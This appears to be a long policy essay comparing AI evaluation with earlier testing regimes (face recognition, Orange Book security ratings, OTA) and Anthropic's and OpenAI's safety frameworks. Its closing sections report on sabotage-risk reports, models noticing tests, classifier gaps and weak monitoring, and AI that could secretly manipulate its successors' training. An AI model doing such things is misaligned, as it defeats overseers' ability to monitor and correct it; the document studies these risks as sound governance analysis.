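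Web companies have moved much faster. According to Fakti's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*, Cloudflare says post-quantum encryption protects 73% of the human traffic on its network. Google has built ML-KEM into its Chrome browser. A browser company can update millions of users' software without asking them to do anything, whereas an agency may have to find and replace thousands of separate devices. The 73% figure doesn't measure progress on signatures, which are a separate part of the move.

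The US government is using its purchases to push others to adopt the new cryptography. The council that writes federal procurement rules has to propose a rule in December 2026 that would require it in contracts. Suppliers that want government business would then have to adopt it, even if no other law requires it. Evaluators of AI models don't yet have a comparable way to drive adoption.

### Face recognition: tests first, standard later

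In 1993 the US Department of Defense started FERET, a programme to find out how well computers could recognise faces. Research teams had mostly tested their software on their own photographs, so nobody could compare the results. FERET's organisers collected more than 14,000 photographs of about 1,200 people, withheld some, and gave every team the same test. They ran three rounds of tests between 1994 and 1996, and larger tests of commercial products began in 2000.

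After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which told the government to work through NIST to develop and certify a technology standard for checking the identity of visa applicants. Because the testers already had a test design, trained staff and companies used to taking part, they could test products from ten companies in the summer of 2002 on about 120,000 photographs from the State Department's visa files.

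The best face recognition products confirmed the identity of about 90% of people in indoor photographs, but only about 50% in outdoor ones, when the testers allowed 1% of impostors through. NIST recommended using fingerprints as well as faces. Without the tests, officials under great pressure to buy something would have had to rely largely on the companies' own claims.

The tests were slower to show how error rates differed between groups of people. The 2002 round showed that the software recognised men better than women and older people better than younger ones, but NIST did not publish a large study of errors by race until December 2019. That study covered 189 algorithms, and many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for African American and Asian faces as for white ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap for Asian faces, which suggests that the training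 photographs mattered.

An average can easily hide a gap like this. Suppose that 95% of the comparisons in a test involve one group, with 1 false match in 10,000, and 5% involve another group, with 10 in 10,000. The overall rate is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 false matches in 10,000

which looks nearly as good as the rate for the larger group. Testers have to decide to report the groups separately, and they need enough photographs of each. NIST could do this in 2019 partly because developers were already sending it their algorithms, so the long-running programme helped to expose a problem that it had been slow to measure.

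### Ten members agree on a text for AI

AI evaluators now have the beginnings of a shared text. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They dropped "safety" from the name, as AISI and CAISI had already done with theirs.

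AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, check the quality of their results, and state how uncertain they are. They should also consider how models perform in different languages and cultures, because safeguards that work in one may fail in another. The members are at least considering uneven performance early, which did not happen with race in the face recognition tests.

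NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called the agreement "preliminary". Most of what the members agreed on is hard to object to, and the questions they left open are more revealing. They had not settled whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, or how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be.

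*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is much more specific. It covers automated evaluations, such as AISI's question sets, in which software grades the answers. It advises evaluators to check a sample of those grades against human judgements, keep full records of each run, and look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online. They should also report any signs that a model has noticed it is being tested.

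One of its most useful rules concerns elicitation. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will usually overstate what the model can do, because some prompts do well by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on n questions, and the model's true success rate is p. If the scores vary independently, the best one will average about

p + 1.87 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

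With 40 questions and a true rate of 35%, the evaluator would report about 49%. The members therefore advise splitting the questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70% to 80% for improving prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% to be used only once, for the final score.

Splitting the questions leaves fewer for the final set, which makes the score less precise. If the final set is a quarter of a 40-question test, a score of 35% on those 10 questions has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, twice as large as on all 40. An evaluator who wants a standard error of 3 points needs about 250 questions in the final set, or 1,000 altogether. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions matters more. A small team with a small test may still have to choose between an inflated score and a very imprecise one.

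The guidance leaves out most of what decision-makers would want to know about dangerous capabilities. It properly covers only one of the four kinds of test that AISI used by 2024, automated questions. Red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of agents are out of scope, although much of the advice also applies to agents. The guidance also doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results, so an evaluator can follow every recommendation and still not know whether a score of 60% in biology is a reason to delay a release.

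Network members have started to fill some gaps with their own papers, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while holding back dangerous details, such as test questions about weapons. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. The network plans to work on agents next.

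The guidance is intended for third-party evaluators, who do not work for the developer and may not work for a government. They do not have to follow it, and it uses "should" throughout. Some of its ideas have more formal backing in Europe, where the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluations that others can reproduce and that hold up outside the test. The advice may spread faster through software than through law, since the network recommends tools such as Inspect that already keep records in a common form.

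### The dispute over the word "standard"

Abdu and Jacobs think that people in AI policy talk about evaluations as if they were standards, which gives the evaluations undeserved authority. They argue that in other industries, experts and affected groups first agree on what a product should achieve, and evaluators then check whether it does. In AI, the tests come first and are used in place of that agreement. New tests appear constantly, often from the companies that sell the models, and nobody has settled which test suits which purpose, so a company can choose the tests that make its model look good.

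Abdu and Jacobs also worry about who becomes an expert. They argue that when a company publishes tests for child safety or election misinformation, it presents a political question as a technical one, and itself as qualified to answer it. Talk of standards can also delay regulation. For example, they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was far less developed than that for cars and aeroplanes, and called for funding to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for more technical research in place of rules, but it can equally be read as a case for preparing the tests that rules would need.

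The network has not replied directly to Abdu and Jacobs. Its best answer would be that agreement between experienced institutes makes evaluations easier to compare, which leaves less room for choosing flattering methods. The guidance also asks evaluators to define what they are measuring and justify their choice of test, which is close to what Abdu and Jacobs want. Government staff wrote it, not companies with models to sell. The network also mostly uses the term "best practice" rather than "standard".

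That addresses the complaint about method better than the one about legitimacy. The guidance still lets evaluators choose among many public tests, as long as they explain their choices. Companies took part in the network's meetings, and civil society groups attended the July meeting in Seoul, but nobody representing the people a model might harm had a vote on what to measure. The network has no rules for voting or balanced representation like those of the International Organization for Standardization.

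Abdu and Jacobs are less convincing when they argue that standards should come before evaluations. The first FERET tests came about seven years before Congress asked for a standard, and the tests that grew out of them showed officials what a standard could realistically require. If testing had waited for an agreed standard, officials would have had no tests to measure with. But FERET's organisers did not claim that a good score made a product fit for border control, and Abdu and Jacobs object mainly to claims of that kind.

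AI evaluators will also find it harder to agree than cryptographers did, because nobody can check as directly whether a high score on biology questions means that a model would help someone make a weapon. Beullens could end the argument about Rainbow by recovering a key, and face recognition testers knew which photographs showed the same person. For AI models, the evidence would have to come from uplift studies and other tests that the network's guidance does not yet cover.

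## When nobody has to use the results: computer security ratings and technology assessment

Even when experts agree on a standard and trained staff test products against it, customers may buy something else. This happened with the US government's computer security ratings, set out in 1983 in a document known as the Orange Book. The government awarded ratings for about 15 years, but few customers asked for the higher ones, and most companies stopped trying to earn them.

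### From locked rooms to shared computers

Until the 1960s, military agencies could protect secret data by locking a computer in a vault and running one job at a time. Time-sharing then let many people use one machine at once, so software had to keep users with low clearances out of their colleagues' secret files. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that "tiger teams" succeeded whenever they tried to get past the controls of existing systems. In 1972 a panel organised by the consultant James Anderson estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not safely keep data of different secrecy levels on one machine.

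The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to access data, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough for experts to analyse completely. Programmers would build it into a "security kernel" at the core of the operating system. The Air Force's main attempt to build one ended in 1976, when its funding ran out.

In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, tried a different approach, in which the Pentagon would publish criteria and test commercial products against them, and companies would build secure computers because customers wanted them. Walker considered placing the testers in the civilian standards agency that is now NIST. Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who ran the American codebreaking agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), objected, pounding his desk and threatening to go to the President. The testing centre opened inside the NSA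 in January 1981 and became the National Computer Security Center in 1985.

### The classes from D to A1

The centre published its criteria in August 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) adopted a revised version as a formal standard. The standard was meant to show manufacturers what to build, help users judge how far they could trust a system, and give buyers requirements to put in contracts.

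The class descriptions below follow the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). The counts come from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) and include repeat evaluations of some products.

| Class | What a product needed | Ratings, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (it had failed to reach a higher class) | Not counted |
| C1 | Controls that let users protect their own files | 1 |
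| C2 | Individual logins and records of what each user did | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, and access rules that users could not override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of those rules, applied to the whole system, and defences against covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A tamper-proof core that checked every access and was small enough to analyse | 5 |
| A1 | The same features as B3, with mathematical analysis of the design | 4 |

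Covert channels leak data through side effects. For instance, a program with access to secrets can keep the processor busy until a particular time, and a program without access can decode a message from when the processor becomes free.

The access rules for B1 and above came from a mathematical model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula. If every user and file has a level, from unclassified to top secret, then

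reading is allowed only if level(user) ≥ level(file)

writing is allowed only if level(user) ≤ level(file)

Without the rule on writing, a hostile program run by someone with a top-secret clearance could copy secrets into a file that anyone can open.

Even A1 required proof only that the design followed the security model, not that the finished code followed the design. Robert Boyer and J Moore, specialists in automated proof, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Computer scientist Peter Neumann defended the requirement, arguing that proving the code is pointless if the design is wrong, and that companies change their products before anyone can finish proving them correct.

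The Pentagon also wrote down what each class was good for. Guidance that the DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) explains gave the minimum class for each value of a "risk index", which is roughly

risk index = secrecy of the most sensitive data − clearance of the least trusted user

The Pentagon had thresholds and a trained team of testers within five years of opening the centre. But a rating did not authorise anyone to use a product for secret work. A separate official had to approve each installation, considering its users, building and data.

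### One product, from idea to cancellation

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a leading computer maker, conceived a security kernel for its VAX machines in 1981 and aimed for an A1 rating. It had a working prototype by 1984.

An evaluation had up to five phases, according to the National Research Council. The company first submitted a proposal. The centre's staff then commented on the product during development, analysed its design in depth, and tested the product and tried to break into it, usually as the company was starting to ship it. For C2 and B1 products, a fifth phase covered later versions, so that the company did not have to restart the evaluation for each one.

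DEC's kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, much larger than the small core Anderson's panel had imagined. Full testing at customers' sites began only in late 1989. By then the VAX model it ran on was old and slow for its price, and many customers were replacing shared machines with individual workstations. To save time, DEC had left out support for Ethernet, the common way of connecting computers, and potential customers complained. Export controls would have made the product hard to sell even to close NATO allies. In 1990, nine years after the project began, DEC cancelled it before the kernel had received a rating.

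Lipner was the manager who made that decision, so his account of weak demand also defends his own judgement. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers. But Honeywell, another computer maker, also found demand weak. The original version of its SCOMP system, the first product with an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3.

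LOCK was another project that aimed for A1. Its security core took 211,000 hours of labour, or about 105 years of full-time work for one person, according to Richard Smith, who worked on the project (Smith 2013, *TCSEC*). The formal analysis required for A1 added about 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software. The team shipped a product but never completed the evaluation.

A company has to recover such costs from its customers:

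break-even price = cost of supplying one copy + (development cost + evaluation cost) / copies sold

If a company had put LOCK's 211,000 hours into a product that sold 30 copies, each customer would have had to pay for about 7,000 hours of work. With 3,000 customers, each would have paid for about 70 hours. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which high prices and old technology drove customers away, and the loss of customers raised prices further.

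### Ratings that arrived too late

Slow evaluation hurt ordinary products too. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and received its C2 rating on 2 December 1999, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). Its successor, Windows 2000, went on sale eleven weeks later. Agencies already using NT 4.0 also had to install a particular update and several fixes to match the version that had passed, according to Route Fifty's *If you need C2 security, you'll have to stick with NT 4.0* (2000).

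The evaluators caused some of the delay. One member of the centre's staff told the National Research Council's committee, "We don't speed things up." Many of the evaluators had recently graduated and had little experience building complex systems.

Evaluators also disagreed with companies about what the criteria meant. A 1982 draft had named example products for each class, including IBM's RACF as a likely C2, but the centre removed the examples before publication. RACF received only a C1 in 1984. People discussing the rating at the time attributed it to the risk that a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people carried out the evaluations. Evaluators and companies argued over phrases such as "named objects" in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between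 1985 and 2000. Evaluators also asked for detailed design documents even at the lower classes, and companies hired people to write documents that their own programmers didn't use.

### Why buyers did not insist

Faster evaluations would have helped, but only if customers cared about the results. The National Research Council's committee examined 30 government requests for bids from 1989, ten of them military. Five contained no security requirements, and only 13 asked bidders to follow the government's security standards. Five of those 13 were military, and three of the five did not specify a security class. The sample was small, but the committee also found examples of agencies relaxing their requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no suitable product met it, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter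 of the committee's report.

The Air Force also adopted a secure database that Sybase had spent five years developing to meet the B1 requirements. The centre could not yet rate the product because it had not finished its criteria for databases. Each decision like this was reasonable for an agency that needed a working system, but together they showed companies that they could sell to the government without a rating.

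A 1987 directive told agencies to use C2 systems by 1992, under the slogan "C2 by '92". This had some effect. Most large companies submitted their standard operating systems for C2, and Lipner says that government customers eventually found it hard to buy one that had not been evaluated. Yet 28 of the 76 ratings came in 1994 and 1995, after the deadline. No company began a new product for B2 or above, where meeting the criteria meant redesigning the system.

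Britain enforced its purchasing rule. Smith reports in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* that companies had to take part in a British evaluation to sell security products to the government. American, British and Australian lists record 242 evaluations between 1984 and 1999, and the yearly average rose from three in the 1980s to about 30 from 1994 on. Most of the growth was in evaluations under the European criteria that Britain used.

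Companies had reasons besides enforcement to choose European evaluation. It cost about $1 million, while one company informally estimated that a roughly comparable American B1 evaluation cost $2.5 million. Europe also used commercial laboratories and let companies choose which security features to have tested. It is unclear from these figures how much of the growth came from Britain's rule and how much from an easier process.

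Many customers also had good reasons not to want the higher ratings. The criteria focused on keeping secrets, while banks worried more about someone altering an account without permission. Few businesses sorted their staff and files into levels of secrecy. The centre could do little about this, because the Computer Security Act of 1987 barred its evaluation programme from directly addressing commercial needs, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*.

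In a Navy experiment with email, even military users found a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model almost unusable. The model's rule on writing, for example, prevents someone working at the secret level from sending an unclassified reply. Designers could exempt certain trusted programs, but every exemption weakened the mathematical guarantee. Weak demand therefore partly reflected real faults in the criteria. If the government had forced agencies to buy such systems, it might have created a market for products that made their work harder.

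The criteria also described single computers at a time when agencies were connecting theirs. Marvin Schaefer, one of the main designers, notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly meant for standalone systems. Users still asked for whole networks to "be B1", although rating each computer could not show that the network was safe. In the summer of 1996, Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled. The centre had the same trouble with its own equipment, as its evaluators shared a computer running Multics, a B2-rated system too old to host their website.

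### What survived

Lipner concludes that the scheme did more harm than good because it drew researchers and companies into building features that hardly anyone used and writing documents that hardly anyone needed. Others think it improved ordinary computers even though few customers cared about the ratings. In 1980 most commercial systems had no security features, according to the National Research Council's committee, but by 1990 many let users control who could open their files. Many people in the field credited government policy with the change. The C2 features, such as individual logins and records of users' actions, are now standard.

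Lipner accepts that this is the best argument for the scheme, but says nobody knows whether companies would have added the features anyway. Businesses were connecting more users to their computers, so they had their own reasons to want passwords and access controls. The features also did not make the rated products hard to break into. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better than others. The centre had checked for the right features and documents, which were only indirect evidence of how well a product would resist an attacker.

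Some of the ideas were used later. The NSA developed SELinux, which gives the Linux operating system access rules that ordinary users cannot override. Lipner wrote in 2015 that few people seemed to use products of this kind, but Google had already built SELinux into Android, which runs on billions of phones. There, SELinux separates apps and system services from one another without requiring owners to label their files as secret. Some of the people involved also went on to other security work. Lipner created Microsoft's company-wide process for writing more secure software, and Walker founded a security consultancy.

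The scheme's most direct successor is the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. It separates which security features a product has from how thoroughly they have been checked, while the Orange Book combined the two. A simple device can therefore earn a high level of assurance without features it doesn't need. Buyers can publish a "protection profile" listing what they want from a type of product, such as a firewall. Commercial laboratories do the testing, and countries accept many of each other's results, which saves companies from repeating an evaluation in every market. By Lipner's count, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

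The Common Criteria led to more evaluations, but they were still slow and expensive. *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2002) reports that certifying Windows 2000 took three years and millions of dollars. By then, Windows XP had been on sale for a year. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) cites studies that put a typical evaluation at two years and $250,000. The number of evaluations still rose from 129 in 2004 to 240 in 2006.

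From 2002, a US policy required national security agencies to buy evaluated products. One supporter called such a rule a "pulling mechanism", according to AFCEA, a defence and electronics association. But a purchasing rule works badly if too few products have passed. In 2006 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the certified list often lacked the products agencies needed, and that the scheme's managers had no evidence that certification improved security, according to Route Fifty's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough*. In 2014 the American scheme stopped doing broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been the Orange Book's main purpose, and began testing only specific features.

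### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get technical advice without having to rely on the President's agencies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw its work. OTA produced about 750 reports on subjects as varied as acid rain, missile defence and medical technology. In its last years it had about 200 staff and an annual budget of about $22 million, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself and its agencies.

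People read OTA's reports, although nobody had to follow the findings. In 1983 OTA reviewed research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. Other groups had campaigned for the ban, so OTA's report was probably one of several causes.

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and closing OTA, a congressional agency, let them start with Congress itself. Critics said that OTA's reports, which often took more than a year, arrived too late for votes. They also said that universities, the National Academies and other congressional agencies could do the same work. Some Republicans also resented OTA's sceptical reports on President Reagan's plan for missile defence. Congress stopped funding OTA, and it closed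 on 29 September 1995.

The complaint about speed resembles the one about the Orange Book, but the two programmes failed for different reasons. Pentagon and government rules called for rated computers, but purchasing officers bought unrated ones. A stricter purchasing rule might have helped if the criteria had suited the buyers. US agencies are now trying such a rule for post-quantum cryptography. A purchasing rule would not have helped OTA, which nobody expected to issue binding decisions. OTA needed enough members of both parties to defend its budget. Its caution about recommending particular policies helped it appear neutral, but may also have left few politicians with a strong reason to fight for it. CAISI could fail for either reason, because nobody has to act on its results and its budget depends on political support.

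Congress later rebuilt much of OTA's work at GAO. In 2002 it had GAO pilot technology assessment with a study of biometrics for border security, a use for which NIST was also testing face recognition. The work became permanent in 2008, and in January 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team, which has since grown to more than 100 people. The team also audits federal science programmes, so not all of its capacity replaces OTA's. GAO's assessments also lack an equivalent of OTA's board, through which members of both parties took a direct part in choosing and overseeing studies. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA and could reopen the office by funding it.

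## Tying test results to decisions inside AI companies

The Pentagon graded computers and left buyers to decide whether to act on the grades, whereas AI companies have promised in advance how they will act on test results. In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a test shows a model has capability X, the company will put precaution Y in place before releasing the model or training a stronger one. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Other leading companies later published their own.

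A company finds it easiest to promise to tie its decisions to test results before it has a dangerous model to sell, because it doesn't yet know what it will have to give up to keep the promise. At that stage it also knows little about how to write the rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is now in its ninth version, and the company has changed or dropped several of the original promises.

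### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

The policy originally sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models with ASL-2 protections, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding against opportunistic theft of their weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. ASL-3 protections have to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released with them.

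The threshold was roughly whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said someone might try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections but applied them anyway, a decision no outside body had to approve. It ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4.

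Anthropic could act quickly because it had started early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company began preparing the protections although its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) includes an October 2024 plan with four layers: limits on who gets access, classifiers (AI models that screen questions and answers as they appear), slower checks on conversations afterwards, and a procedure for responding when someone gets past the other three. About seven months passed between that plan and the release of Opus 4, so precautions also take time to prepare.

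Classifiers also need checking. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to an online commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low". Testing the model's capabilities would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the screening.

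### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months after Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run commands on a computer and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's framework has a "High" rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave the agent this rating and activated the associated safeguards, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

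The agent had scored about as well on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not rated High, so a jump in scores can't explain why OpenAI rated the agent High. Like Anthropic, OpenAI made the decision itself. It later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating for the same reasons. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof.

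### Who has to prove what

Both companies acted because their tests could not rule the danger out. Anthropic's policy required this. Since October 2024 the company had needed to make a case that a model was far enough below a threshold, and if it couldn't, the stronger precautions applied. A simplified comparison shows the difference. Let T be the score that marks the threshold and m the margin of error. A company that waits for proof of danger follows the rule

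add the precaution if score − m > T

while a company that needs proof of safety follows the rule

add the precaution unless score + m < T

Suppose that T is 60% and a model answers half of 40 questions correctly. The margin of error is about 15 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 35% to 65%. The first company does nothing, and the second adds the precaution. If the second company had used 100 questions and got the same score, its margin would have been just under 10 points, and it could have released the model without the precaution. A company that has to prove safety must add precautions when its results are too uncertain, which gives it a reason to build better tests.

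Adding more questions reduces sampling error, but it can't settle the harder question of whether a novice could turn good answers into a working weapon, and nobody can ethically run the full experiment that would. Results are also uncertain because testers may not draw out everything a model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic methods, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

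As models improve, tests also stop being able to rule out dangerous capabilities, whether or not the danger is real. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to establish and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what its policy would have required above the threshold. Writing an extra report takes much less work than defending a company's computers against the best-funded attackers in the world, and a company that needed such defences before it could continue might have to stop for a long time.

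### Anthropic gives up its promise to stop alone

Two weeks after that report, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

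Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations involving models capable enough to cross its threshold for automated research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have good safety arguments, and it can't yet match those arguments. The first situation may be rare, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

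The policy has become stricter in other ways. These are some of the main changes:

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Six months between full tests instead of three; no fixed list of tests; ability to self-replicate no longer triggers stronger protections automatically | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; company must argue that a model is well below each threshold |
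| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No promise to stop regardless of competitors | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | None | A company trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
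| 3.4 (July 2026) | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all with regular clearance | Company must disclose that it has redacted a public report |

The change in version 2.1 drew criticism when Anthropic released Opus 4. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day of the release, Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one contained thresholds for ASL-4.

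GovAI's analysts thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the revised policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, having to stop while others continued, so nobody found out whether it would have kept its original promise.

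### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic held back a model even though no threshold required it to. Its current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for automated research, and for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. It has none for hacking, and the updates since April don't mention removing one.

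The evidence was much more conclusive than for Opus 4. Mythos Preview had found numerous flaws in real software, which the software's makers could check themselves. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi judged that a public release would have given attackers new ways into essentially all the world's software, including every major browser and operating system. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their products first. AISI's independent results came out only after Anthropic had announced its decision.

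Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says he thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months over its competitors by waiting. He was defending the company's record against a critic, Nathan Calvin, and had good reason to emphasise the loss. But the restricted release is public record, and selling the model to everyone would almost certainly have brought in more money at first.

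### One threshold from test to precaution

Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for automated research because AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely.

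Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together is worth a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, the increase in one year would be

9 × 9 = 81

A single test can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI progress. Anthropic has to compare the recent trend in its models' capabilities with the trend before AI contributed much to research, then judge how much of any speed-up came from AI rather than from extra staff or computers. In August 2026 it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of the report.

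METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR later estimated the acceleration at about 2, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3. That range was too wide to establish whether the company had reached 2.

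On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the rule covers expected progress as well as observed progress. This lets the company act before the acceleration shows up in test scores, but outsiders can't check its forecast because they haven't seen it.

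At this point, under the policy, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to research stronger defences against theft, examine its models' tendencies systematically, and publish what it finds, with at least one outside review. It planned, too, to become better at getting past its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal for its biological weapons classifiers on 6 October, nearly three months early.

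None of these steps is a pause, but Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic did postpone training its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei said that the company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training, and that no incident had prompted the change. The 2023 policy was meant to make such delays automatic, but management decided on this one.

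Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and how to respond to it. The company tells its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust about the decision afterwards. It needs their approval for a risk report only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already creating similar risks.

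### METR's reviews

Anthropic asks outsiders, including METR, to check its reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Anthropic's case that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's first regular risk report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

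In its review of 20 October 2026, METR examined the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, which covers, for example, AI systems that could secretly manipulate how a company trains their successors. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or its training of the models. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

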